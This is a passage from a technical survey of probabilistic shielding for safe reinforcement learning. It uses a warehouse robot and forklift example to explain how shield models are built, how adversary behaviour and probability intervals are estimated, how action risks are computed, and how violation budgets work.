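Its round-trip risk of 0.271 overestimates the real risk only if the shelf is empty, because the robot then returns unloaded and the real risk is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. A successful pick-up is the worse outcome for collisions, but a failed one could be worse under a different specification, such as a rule against entering the exit lane without a parcel. The designer doesn't need to work out which case applies, since the shield computation automatically takes the worst outcome.

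A designer can also add shelves back to the model one at a time. Suppose only three of the 20 shelf positions lie beyond the crossing. A fragment with the bits for those three has $1{,}800 \times 2^3 = 14{,}400$ states and gives the exact risk of a trip from the crossing to any of them and back.

Leaving variables free can produce false alarms. Biere and colleagues checked 20 assertions about the PowerPC circuits with the circuits' inputs unconstrained, and the checker found violations of 12. After inspecting the violations and talking to the circuit designers, they concluded that all of them seemed to come from inputs that could never occur. A false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, but the same kind of error in a shield blocks safe actions throughout training. This should be much less of a problem in the warehouse fragment, because only the outcome of a pick-up is free.

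Clarke and colleagues go further and merge variable values that neither the program's conditions nor the specification distinguishes. In one of their examples, two variables with three values each have nine combinations. The conditions test only whether the variables are equal, whether the first is smaller, and whether the second is 2, so five classes are enough. Similarly, a robot's load in kilograms could be reduced to two values if the movement rules only test whether it exceeds 50. Merged values may still lead to different later values, so the smaller model is generally an over-approximation.

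This extra reduction helped with a Fujitsu chip design of about 500 latches, which a model checker with cone-of-influence reduction could not verify. Clarke and colleagues' method abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and found a subtle error after three refinements of the model.

### Generating the model from the environment's definition

Dependency analysis requires written transition rules. Most reinforcement learning environments provide these only as simulation code, if at all. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, count the modelling work among the main obstacles to using shields. The designer has to know a formal modelling language and work out which details are irrelevant to safety. Their software removes part of this work for one family of environments.

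The environments come from MiniGridSafe, an extension of the grid-world library MiniGrid. Users can add slippery tiles that push the agent sideways, actions that sometimes repeat, and other actors with tasks such as going to a certain tile or following the agent. A single function call translates the environment into the language of the model checker PRISM. The user then supplies a safety property, such as "never enter the lava", and the software computes the risk of every action.

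The generated model contains the regions of the grid, the limits on movement, the conditions that end an episode, and the probabilities of slipping. It is an MDP without rewards, or a game if there are other actors. The translation assumes that these actors behave adversarially, so it apparently discards some information in the environment definition, such as the fixed patrol route a user can give an actor.

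Pranger and Könighofer say that a shield's model should keep only the features relevant to the specification, and they present the translation to PRISM as an automated way to obtain such a model. But in their workflow, the software generates the model before the user supplies the property, and they mention no step that removes variables irrelevant to that property. Translating every variable of the example warehouse would produce 1.9 billion states, and their shield computation has to list states individually, which they acknowledge limits it to small state spaces. The transition rules are explicit in the generated PRISM code, so a cone-of-influence reduction, which removes variables that cannot affect the property, seems a natural next step.

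A generated model matches the environment definition by construction, and the user does not have to write the abstraction map. For any other environment, the user writes the map as a Python function that turns each observation into values for the model's variables, and an error in that function puts the shield in the wrong state. Neither method checks the definition against the real world. If the programmer of a warehouse simulator forgot that a load slows the robot down, the generated model would omit that effect too.

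### Choosing variables from data

Little published work seems to choose a shield's variables by testing on data which ones matter. Several methods described in the related work of *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* come close. These shields build a finite abstraction from past observations, learn an automaton, or use a neural network's compressed representation of what the agent observes. Each approach produces a compact model, but that alone does not establish that a particular variable, such as the load, is safe to drop. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also point out that shields on learned dynamics generally lack guarantees for a finite number of samples.

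A direct test is to record many transitions and check whether, for the same positions and action, the next positions depend on the load. In version B, this means distinguishing a collision risk of 0.1 from one of 0.19. The standard calculation for comparing two proportions gives about 240 crossings with each load for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Together, these crossings would involve about 70 collisions, which do no harm in a simulator that models the load.

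A designer who relies on records from normal operation can also drop a variable that affects safety. Suppose that forklift traffic halves during the lunch break, so that the forklift arrives with probability 0.05 in each exposed step instead of 0.1, and that the operators send loaded robots across only then. Loaded robots now collide on $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75$ per cent of crossings and empty ones, which cross at other times, on 10 per cent, so the load appears to make no difference. If the designer drops it and an agent later crosses loaded in the afternoon, the risk of collision is 19 per cent.

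Statisticians call this confounding, and causal inference offers ways to correct for it. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) uses such methods to design controllers for random environments with hidden variables. To its authors' knowledge, it is the first work to do so with a guarantee that a safe action always remains available. The paper addresses how to keep a controller safe when hidden variables distort the data, not how to choose variables for a fragment.

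A designer who can set the load at random before each crossing can avoid confounding. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample every state and action, which would allow this. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that every run starts from the same initial state, so its data cover only the states that the agent's own choices lead to.

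Another approach is to measure how much worse decisions become when a variable is missing. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, do this for a controller that decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. They compare the lowest average loss that any controller could achieve with the full record of each situation to the lowest achievable when controllers must treat all situations with the same reduced input alike. For the small language model SmolLM2, the reduced input was the governing policy and two on/off features of the model's internal activity. On 96 situations from policy areas not used for fitting, the lowest achievable loss rose by 0.1166 with one set of features and 0.1082 with another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

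These numbers don't apply directly to shields, but the method could compare collision risks with and without a variable. Li and Shen also identify two pitfalls that would apply. A rare situation adds little to an average loss, even if the reduced input makes it impossible to handle safely, and a shield has to handle rare situations. Comparing merged states two at a time can also miss a conflict. Suppose the fragment omits which of three lanes is blocked, and the robot collides if it enters the blocked one. Any two of the three cases share a safe lane, but no lane is safe in all three. The robot can do no better than pick a lane at random, with a one-third risk of collision. The quotient condition doesn't have this problem, because if every pair of merged states has equal transition probabilities, the whole group does.

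### Why data cannot certify that a variable is irrelevant

Suppose that in one warehouse the load has no effect anywhere, and in another it makes the robot skid on a wet ramp that no robot has ever used. Both warehouses produce the same records with the same probabilities, so a procedure that uses only the records can't distinguish them. If it leaves the load out of the model, it is wrong about the second warehouse.

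The confidence intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use make the same point in numbers. If a transition has not occurred in $N$ samples, the upper limit on its probability is

$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N},$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted probability of error for that transition. With $\tau = 0.05$, the limit is 0.31 after 10 samples and 0.00018 after 20,000, the smallest and largest sample sizes in their experiments. It never reaches zero. Without any samples, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

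Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, so that they can rule out a transition entirely. If the minimum is 0.01 and $\tau = 0.05$, then 368 samples that all lead to the same next state are enough to exclude any other next state. But the minimum is itself domain knowledge, and the method still needs samples from every state and action.

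The number of situations to sample grows quickly with the number of omitted variables. The shelves alone can be filled in over a million ways for each pair of positions, and a working warehouse will produce only a small share of them. A statistical model can fill the gaps by assuming, for example, that each shelf has a separate effect, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption as well as the data.

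Shielded training makes the gaps worse, because the shield keeps the agent out of risky situations, where an omitted variable may matter most. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a related problem. In the extreme, an overly cautious shield stops all exploration, so the agent never collects the data needed to relax the shield.

Data are more useful for showing that a variable matters than for showing that it doesn't. One reliable difference between loaded and empty crossings is enough reason to add the load. A test that finds no difference only limits how large the effect can be in the situations it covered. If a randomized trial at one crossing showed with 95 per cent confidence that a load adds at most 0.02 to the collision risk, the designer could leave the load out and allow for an extra 0.02 at that crossing. To do the same at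 other crossings, the designer would need to run trials there or have a reason to believe they are like the first.

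## Modelling how adversaries and obstacles move

After choosing the fragment's variables, the designer must specify its transitions. In the warehouse, the floor plan determines where each of the robot's moves leads. The forklift is harder to describe because someone else drives it, so the designer needs a behaviour model, which describes how the forklift may move from each position. A probabilistic model gives the frequency of each move, usually estimated from observations, while a worst-case model lists only the possible moves.

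### Counting an adversary's moves

A forklift driver may react to the robot, so the frequencies can depend on both positions. The designer would then need a separate set of frequencies for each of the 900 position pairs, and many pairs would rarely occur during observation. Jansen and colleagues reduce the work by dividing the floor into zones relative to the adversary, such as "near and to the east" or "far and to the south". For an adversary at node $v$, a function $z_v$ gives every node a colour from a small set $C$, and nodes of the same colour form a zone.

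An observer then fills in a histogram $h$. The entry $h((v,v'),c)$ counts how often the adversary moved from $v$ to $v'$ while the agent was in the zone with colour $c$. Dividing each count by the total for the same node and zone gives the behaviour model, a probability distribution $B(v,c)$ over the adversary's next moves:

$$B(v,c)(v,v') = \frac{h((v,v'),c)}{\sum_{w} h((v,w),c)}.$$

The sum runs over all nodes $w$ that the adversary can reach from $v$ in one move.

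Suppose the forklift stands at a junction just west of a crossing, and an observer has recorded 300 of its moves from there:

| Forklift's move | Count, robot near and east | Probability | Count, robot far away | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, onto the crossing | 20 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.40 |
| North | 60 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.25 |
| West | 120 | 0.60 | 35 | 0.35 |
| Total | 200 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

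The driver tends to stay off the crossing when the robot is close. The first probability, 0.10, is the arrival probability in the earlier crossing examples. Without zones, the estimate would be 60 out of 300, or 0.20, which is twice the rate that applies when the robot is on the crossing.

In the resulting MDP, the agent's move always succeeds, and each adversary then moves at random according to its own behaviour model. The states still contain exact positions, so zones only reduce the number of distributions to estimate. With four zones, the forklift needs $30 \times 4 = 120$ distributions instead of 900.

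Jansen and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to work out how much data is needed. By this bound, estimating one probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 observations. At that rate, 120 distributions need about 89,000 observations and 900 need about 664,000.

This saving relies on an adversary at a given node behaving the same way wherever the agent is within a zone. Suppose the driver can see the robot in only half of the near zone. In 100 of the 200 observations the robot was visible, and the forklift entered the crossing twice. In the other 100 a shelf hid the robot, and the forklift entered 18 times. The model gives 0.10 in both cases, although a hidden robot faces a risk of about 0.18. More observations would only make the 0.10 estimate more precise, so the designer would have to split the zone.

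Zones also make it possible to reuse a behaviour model. Jansen and colleagues observe each adversary in small arenas and apply the resulting model to larger ones, up to a Pac-Man maze of 27 by 25 cells with four ghosts. Their histogram is defined to count moves along the edges of one arena, so transferring it requires grouping moves by something both arenas share, such as direction relative to the agent. The adversary must also have the same habits in both arenas. A driver who waits at corners in a small hall might not do so in a large one when facing a delivery deadline.

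Estimation errors build up as the shield looks further ahead, which is one reason Jansen and colleagues give for computing risks over a limited horizon. If the forklift's real arrival probability is 0.12 per exposed step and the model has 0.10, the error over one step is 0.02. Over ten exposed steps, the real risk is $1-0.88^{10} \approx 0.72$ and the model's is $1-0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, so the error grows to about 0.07.

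### Allowing every legal move

A designer who has no observations they trust can let the adversary make any legal move. The fragment then becomes a game against an opponent, as in the water tank example, but it can also include chance events, such as slipping on the floor.

One of Pranger and Könighofer's MiniGridSafe environments has an adversary of this kind, a blue figure that patrols a fixed route. The agent has to reach a goal on a grid without being caught. It receives 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 if caught, and loses 0.01 per step. The shield's model omits the adversary's route, and they set the permitted risk to zero. Over five training runs, shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. Unshielded agents never learned to avoid it effectively, and the number of catches rose throughout training.

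With a worst-case model, a shield can guarantee that the adversary will never catch the agent, provided the agent starts in a state from which it can always escape. Any action with zero worst-case risk leads only to states that also offer such an action, so the agent can continue safely indefinitely. The guarantee holds for every route the adversary might take, so an operator could change the patrol without recomputing the shield. The experiment does not test this wider claim because the adversary kept to one route.

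With a probabilistic model, a shield can only limit the probability of a violation, and the limit is valid only if the adversary moves with the modelled frequencies. Pranger and Könighofer's other example uses an MDP to model an agent walking beside lava on tiles where it may slip. With permitted risks of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents still fell into the lava a few times during training. Slipping is a physical process with a fixed probability, so a probabilistic model suits it better than it would suit an opponent that can change its behaviour.

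The stronger, worst-case guarantee can greatly reduce reward. When the forklift stands next to the crossing, it could enter at the next step, so the worst-case risk of crossing is 1 instead of 0.1. A shield that permits no risk makes the robot wait until the forklift is too far away to reach the crossing while the robot is on it, however long the forklift stays parked there.

The robot may also enter the game in a position where the forklift can force a collision. Every action then has a worst-case risk of 1. When no action meets the limit, Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back to the actions with the lowest risk, so here it allows every action. A probabilistic model would still distinguish an action with a risk of 0.1 from one with a risk of 0.6. Ruling out moves that the forklift cannot make, such as driving the wrong way down a one-way aisle, reduces the problem without requiring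 knowledge of how often the forklift makes each move, but each rule adds an assumption that has to hold.

### Obstacles that move continuously

Real robots and forklifts move continuously. The usual worst-case model for this limits their speed, acceleration and braking, and allows any movement within those limits.

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, use models of this kind for agents that learn from images. Their simplest example is a vehicle that approaches a fixed obstacle. The vehicle has speed $v$, can brake at a rate $B$, and chooses a new acceleration $a$ at least every $T$ seconds. Let $d$ be the measured gap to the obstacle and $\epsilon$ the largest possible error in that measurement. The choice of $a$ is safe if

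$$2B(d-\epsilon) > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2+2Tv).$$

Under this condition, the vehicle can accelerate at $a$ for $T$ seconds and still stop before it reaches the obstacle. For a warehouse robot with $v=2$ m/s, $B=2$ m/s², $T=0.5$ s and $\epsilon=0.1$ m, accelerating at 1 m/s² is safe if the gap exceeds about 2.8 m. Braking at the full rate is safe if the gap exceeds 1.1 m.

A proof that such a rule prevents collisions must cover infinitely many positions and speeds, so no program can check them one at a time. Hunt and colleagues prove it with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine step-by-step decisions with differential equations. They turn the proved condition into a monitor that checks each action during training, and the software replaces any action that fails with a randomly chosen safe one.

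If an oncoming forklift can travel at up to 2 m/s, it can cover 3.5 m in the 1.75 seconds the robot needs to accelerate and then stop, so the required gap grows from 2.8 m to about 6.3 m. Even with that gap, the forklift can drive into the stopped robot. Guarantees for moving obstacles therefore often concern the robot's own behaviour. Passive safety, for instance, means that the robot is never moving when a collision occurs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves passive safety and several related properties for moving obstacles, allowing for errors in sensing and steering. If the warehouse forklift can move in any way, the requirement "never collide" may have to become "never collide while the robot is moving".

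Hunt and colleagues' shield gets its information from an object detector, a neural network that locates the safety-relevant objects in each image. The learning agent receives the whole image. In one environment, it collects X marks for reward and must avoid O marks. The detector locates the agent and the O marks but not the X marks, so nobody has to label objects that only affect the reward. The researchers trained the detector on synthetic pictures made by pasting a single image of each object onto a background.

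Their safety theorem needs four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance $\epsilon$ of its true position, and the designer knows an upper limit on the number of objects.
2. Training starts in a safe state, and every state that the agent reaches through safe actions offers another safe action.
3. The model of the environment allows every movement that can really happen, which makes it an over-approximation.
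4. A simplified model of the agent's own behaviour meets the same requirement.

Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. That seems right for the last three if engineers know the machines well, but the first is much stronger than ordinary detection accuracy because it has to hold in every image. It also does not cover objects that the detector misses altogether. An upper limit on the number of objects does not help, because if there may be up to three forklifts and the detector finds two, the monitor cannot distinguish an absent third forklift from an undetected one. Hunt and colleagues suggest protecting the detector against adversarial inputs as a next step.

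In four simulated environments with simple graphics, the shielded agents took no unsafe actions during training. Agents trained with the same algorithm but no shield took between about 3,700 and 14,000, depending on the environment. Shielded agents scored 967 points in a car-following task, compared with 529 for unshielded agents, and the two scored about the same in the other three environments. In one environment, hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new items to collect, so breaking the safety rule can raise the agent's score. The shield prevented these collisions even though its model didn't include the items.

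A second theorem states that if the learning algorithm finds the best policy without a shield, it finds the best safe policy with one. The reward may depend on anything in the image. The loss from the urgent parcels cannot arise here because the specification permits no risk. But the proof assumes that the monitor separates safe from unsafe actions exactly. If a large $\epsilon$ or an overly wide model makes the monitor block harmless actions, the agent may lose reward, and the theorem does not account for this loss.

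### Learning intervals instead of single probabilities

Between a single estimated frequency and a model that allows everything, a designer can use a range of probabilities for each transition. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute such ranges with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to find a confidence interval for a proportion. Suppose that $k$ out of $N$ samples led to a certain next state, and let $\tau$ be the permitted probability of error. The lower and upper limits are

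$$\check P = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k,\,N-k+1\right), \qquad \hat P = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k+1,\,N-k\right),$$

except that the lower limit is 0 if $k=0$ and the upper limit is 1 if $k=N$. Here $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(q;a,b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$. In plainer terms, the upper limit is the transition probability at which $k$ or fewer occurrences would have a chance of only $\tau/2$.

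For the forklift entering the crossing while the robot is near, $\tau=0.05$ gives these intervals:

| Observations | Entries | Interval | Worst-case risk for a loaded robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.003 to 0.445 | 0.692 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.062 to 0.150 | 0.278 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.087 to 0.114 | 0.215 |

The intervals define a robust MDP, so the shield uses the worst distribution they allow. This is the worst-case model when there is no data, and the estimated risk approaches the true value of 0.19 as data accumulates, if the fragment omits nothing that affects safety.

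All the intervals must be correct at the same time, which happens with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$ if the model has $\psi$ transitions. If the possible transitions are unknown, $\psi$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the 900 position pairs and five possible moves, that is about 4 million, so an overall confidence of 95 per cent requires a $\tau$ of about $1.2\times10^{-8}$.

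The smaller $\tau$ requires only modestly more sampling, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of $1/\tau$. Ruling out unseen transitions in the previous section's example took 368 samples at $\tau=0.05$, and it takes 1,881 at the smaller $\tau$. Leaving out the parcels saves far more samples than this adds, because the fragment has 4,500 combinations of state and action to sample, while the full model has about 9.4 billion.

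The rule for ruling out unseen transitions is hard to satisfy when movement is random. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues rule them out only when the lower limits on the probabilities of all observed next states add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the assumed minimum probability of any possible transition. For the forklift's three moves at the junction, the lower limits after 200 observations add up to about 0.83. With $p_{\min}=0.01$ they would have to exceed 0.99, which takes roughly 60,000 observations even at $\tau=0.05$. A more direct calculation needs only 368 observations, because a fourth move with probability 0.01 or more would stay unseen in all of them with a probability of at most $0.99^{368}$, or about 0.025.

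Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields: one with the exact probabilities, one with point estimates, and two with intervals. They gave one interval shield the set of possible transitions and the other only $p_{\min}$. The tests used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. In Pac-Man, the ghost heads towards Pac-Man with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks one of its other moves at random. Dropping the coins from the shield's model, which could be in up to $2^{28}$ configurations, left 4,624 states. In one of the streaming tasks, the shield needed only a danger level and the time, because the data buffer affected only the reward. This reduced the number of states from 44,440 to 2,222.

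With few samples, point estimates often led to good rewards but violated the safety limit. This can happen at the crossing, for example, if the forklift stays away in all ten observations, which has probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ and makes the point estimate of the risk zero. The interval shields stayed within the limit at every sample size for which a shield could be built. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, rewards under the interval shields came close to those under the exact model.

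The safety measurements are coarse, with 15 episodes per evaluation and results averaged over three random seeds. A policy with a violation probability of 0.10, twice the limit in the ordinary Pac-Man task, would complete 15 episodes without a violation about one time in five. The point estimates failed often enough for their failures to be convincing, but confidence in the interval shields has to come mainly from the theorem.

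### Learning the probabilities during training

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their samples in a simulator before training starts. A fixed set of past records can replace the simulator. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen use such a dataset to compute intervals for the transition probabilities, rule out transitions that cannot occur, and build the shield for the worst probabilities within the intervals.

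A designer with neither a suitable simulator nor records has to learn the model while the agent acts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, extends the same kind of shield to this setting. The method starts from a known list of possible transitions and counts how often the agent experiences each one. After every 1,000 episodes, it updates the intervals and recomputes the shield.

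Brorholt and colleagues tested the method in five environments, with 100 repetitions of each configuration. In one, an aircraft has to keep its vertical distance from another that changes altitude at random. The other four have fixed hazards, such as holes or a predator that stays in place, and one or two updates were enough there for most ways of estimating the probabilities. The estimates improved most slowly for the aircraft. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the extra data needed to learn how a moving opponent behaves.

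In an environment where the agent flies close to a gravity well, 99.2 per cent of episodes ended in a violation under the final unshielded policies. The rate was about 4 per cent with the adaptive shield and 4.5 per cent with a shield that had the true probabilities. The adaptive shield was more restrictive, though, with an average reward of about 8 instead of 20. In the aircraft environment, 8.3 per cent of episodes under the final policies were unsafe, although the shield was set to permit actions with at most 5 per cent risk. Often no action met that limit under the worst-case estimates, so the shield permitted the actions closest to the safest one.

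Wider intervals do not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft environment, an agent may find a mediocre route early and follow it often. The intervals along that route shrink, so it looks safer than routes the agent has hardly tried, and the shield then keeps the agent on it. Updating the shield more often made the agent less safe in this environment. With an update every 250 episodes, 12.9 per cent of final episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0 per cent with an update every 2,000. This may be because early updates restrict the agent to a route before it has explored many others.

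To keep learning about other routes, the agent ignores the shield on 5 per cent of its steps and picks any action at random. An aircraft episode lasts 20 steps, so about 64 per cent of episodes contain at least one such choice. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random choices to actions the shield permits, agents in two of the environments failed to find better routes. The shield's limit does not apply to the unshielded choices, and in a real warehouse some of them could end in collisions.

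## Computing the shield and running it beside the learner

Once the fragment has states and transition probabilities, a program can compute the action risk of every move. This is the probability of a violation after the move if the robot takes the safest available action at every later step. The shield then applies a rule to these risks and blocks the moves that fail it.

### From transition probabilities to action risks

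The proof that a quotient preserves risk used $V_n$, the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $n$ steps. Value iteration, the usual method for computing risks, calculates $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on in turn for all 900 position pairs. The risk of action $a$ in fragment state $x$ over a horizon of $h$ steps is

$$r_h(x,a) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,V_{h-1}(x').$$

Suppose the robot is at a junction near the forklift and can wait, turn north or cross. Waiting leads to a collision with probability 0.02, and crossing leads to one with probability 0.10. The north aisle is a dead end. The first step there is safe, but with probability 0.2 the forklift follows the robot in, and the safest next move then has a collision risk of 0.2. There are no other dangers.

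With a horizon of one step, the risks of waiting, turning north and crossing are 0.02, 0 and 0.10, so the shield would rate turning north into the dead end as the safest choice. With a horizon of two or more steps, the risk of turning north rises to $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$.

With a finite horizon, the program can stop after $h$ rounds. If the horizon is infinite, stopping early underestimates the risk. Suppose a trapped robot has a 0.01 chance of a collision in every step and a 0.01 chance that the forklift leaves for good. Its true risk is 0.5, but ten rounds of value iteration give only 0.09.

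Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) need an upper bound on the risk, so they use interval iteration, which adds a second calculation that starts at 1 and works downwards. After 200 rounds, the trapped robot's risk is known to lie between 0.491 and 0.509. The downward calculation can get stuck at 1 in a state where the robot can park safely forever, because waiting leads back to the same state and reproduces its initial value. The program has to find such states beforehand and set their risk to 0.

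### Which actions the shield blocks

Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, their shield permits action $a$ in state $x$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(x,a) \le \min_{a'} r(x,a').$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may have up to twice the lowest available risk. A larger $\delta$ is stricter: 1 permits only the safest actions, while 0 permits everything. An absolute threshold $\lambda$ instead permits every action with a risk of at most $\lambda$. For the three actions at the junction, the rules give these results:

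| Action | Risk | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.2$ | $\lambda=0.05$ | $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.02 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked |
| Turn north | 0.04 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked |
| Cross | 0.10 | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked |

An absolute threshold's main drawback, shown in the last column, is that it can leave the robot with no permitted action. The $\delta$ rule always permits the safest action, because multiplying a risk by a number no greater than 1 cannot increase it.

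But the $\delta$ rule becomes very strict when the safest action has no risk, and very lenient when even the safest action is dangerous. If the forklift drives away from the junction and waiting becomes free of risk, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. Any positive $\delta$ then blocks every action with positive risk, even a risk of one in a million. The blocking lasts for the rest of the run, because a zero-risk action leads only to states that also offer a zero-risk action. The exception is when risk is computed over a finite horizon, since new dangers can still come into range. Heck and colleagues found that in all their test environments, the lowest risk at the start was zero and the $\delta$ rule permitted no risky choices. But if the safest action has a risk of 0.6, $\delta = 0.5$ permits even an action that makes a collision certain.

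Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering $\delta$ temporarily when the learner stops making progress. This takes no new computation, because the shield stores the risks in a table. But it doesn't help in states where the lowest risk is zero, unless $\delta$ reaches zero and the shield stops blocking anything. Heck and colleagues also test an additive version of the rule, which allows a fixed amount of risk above the minimum and so can permit small risks in these states.

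### Looking up the state during a run

The shield's table for the warehouse has 4,500 entries, one for each position pair and each of five possible moves. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It reads the full state, including the shelves and the load.
2. It applies the abstraction map, which keeps only the two positions.
3. It looks up the five risks for that position pair and applies the rule.
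4. It gives the learner the full state and the list of permitted moves.
5. It carries out the move that the learner picks, and the learner receives the next state and the reward.

The learner can therefore turn towards a full shelf and ignore an empty one, even though the shield permits the same moves in both cases. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) require merged states to offer the same actions, so the chosen move needs no translation. If the specification needs a larger automaton, as the water tank's three-second rule does, the software also updates the automaton's state at each step and uses it in the lookup.

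### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

Suppose the robot can always wait without risk, and each crossing has a collision risk of 0.01. A shield with $\lambda = 0.01$ permits every crossing. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one collision in 100 crossings is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. Each risk in the table is correct, but it assumes that the robot behaves as safely as possible after the current action, and the learner has no reason to do that.

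The $\delta$ rule has the same problem. In an example from Heck and colleagues, put here in warehouse terms, a robot's route has three crossings, each with a collision risk of 0.1. The robot can detour around either of the first two, but not the third. The specification allows a total risk of 0.2, so the robot can use one of the first two crossings, for a total risk of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, but not both, which would raise the total to $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$.

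At each of the first two crossings, the table gives a risk of 0.19 for crossing and 0.1 for the detour. A shield with $\delta = 0.5$ permits both crossings because $0.5 \times 0.19$ is less than 0.1, and an absolute threshold of 0.2 also permits both. To enforce the limit without forbidding one of the crossings outright, the shield's decision at the second crossing has to depend on what the robot did at the first.

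*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges a related weakness in its absolute threshold. Its shield has no memory, so a run can reach a state where no action meets the limit, even if every earlier action did. This is because a permitted risk of 0.04 may be a 4 per cent chance of entering a state where a collision is unavoidable.

Jansen and colleagues mention a more cautious way to calculate an action's risk, which assumes the learner will take the most dangerous later actions instead of the safest. The result is an upper bound on the risk, whatever the learner does afterwards. But if a robot could later drive into a parked forklift, almost every action it can take now has a worst-case risk of 1, so a shield using this calculation would usually leave it with no permitted actions.

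Another option is to divide the total limit among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield that can switch from the learner to a safe backup policy. The probability of a violation over the whole run stays within the total limit if the backup policy meets that limit from the start and the step limits add up to no more than it. The proof uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

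How the designer divides the limit among the steps strongly affects which actions the shield allows. Dividing 0.05 equally over 100 steps allows a risk of 0.0005 per step, which rules out every crossing with a risk of 0.01. The robot could make five such crossings and stay within the limit, with a total risk of about 0.049.

### Letting the learner allocate a violation budget

The 2025 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues lets the learner decide where to take risks. The software adds the current violation budget, written $q$ here, to the state.

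At each step, the learner chooses a probability $v_a$ for each action and a budget $b(s')$ for each possible next state. Its choice must satisfy

$$\sum_a v_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\,b(s') \le q, \qquad b(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$. The second condition prevents the learner from promising a lower risk than it can achieve.

Suppose the robot uses the first of the three crossings under a limit of 0.2. A collision has a budget of 1, so the budget $b$ on the far side must satisfy $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,b \le 0.2$, which gives $b \le 0.111$. The second crossing needs a budget of 0.19 and the detour needs 0.1, so the robot can choose the second crossing with probability at most 0.12. If it takes the detour at the first crossing, it keeps the full 0.2 budget and can choose the second crossing with any probability.

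The bound $\beta$ must be an upper bound on the risk because the lower values from ordinary value iteration would break the guarantee. After ten rounds of ordinary value iteration, the trapped robot's estimated risk is 0.09, so the software would accept a budget of 0.1 for that state even though no policy can reduce its risk below 0.5. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also require every state to have an action whose expected next bound is at most the current state's $\beta$, so that the learner always has a permitted choice.

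A neural network cannot easily output choices from a set whose size changes with the state and the budget. The budget condition is a single linear inequality, so every extreme point of the permitted set mixes at most two actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore have the network output two actions in order of preference, together with the budgets. If the first action fits the budget, the software uses it. If only the second fits, the software mixes the two and gives the first as much probability as the budget allows. If neither fits, it uses a weighted average of the extreme points that do. For example, if the network outputs "cross" and then "detour" with a budget of 0.111, the robot would cross about 12 per cent of the time.

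The 2025 safety guarantee requires a finite model with known safety dynamics and a starting bound $\beta$ no greater than the overall limit $p$. If some policy also has a risk strictly below $p$, the best return under the shield approaches the best return of any safe policy in the modelled MDP as the bounds approach the true lowest risks.

In exchange, the learner's problem is harder, because it has to observe an extra continuous number and learn how to allocate the budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this may slow training. An existing agent trained without budgets cannot use this shield without retraining or extra software that chooses the budgets.

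*ProSh* (2025) uses a budget without a model of the environment. It limits the expected discounted cost, estimates future costs from experience, and restricts the learner's action probabilities before the software draws an action. Its guarantee includes a margin of error of

$$\frac{\gamma_c\,\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the error in the learned cost estimates and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of only 0.001 gives a margin of 0.099, about twice a budget of 0.05. The margin shrinks to zero as the estimates converge, but this offers little protection early in training, when the estimates are poor.

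### Shields that work with any agent

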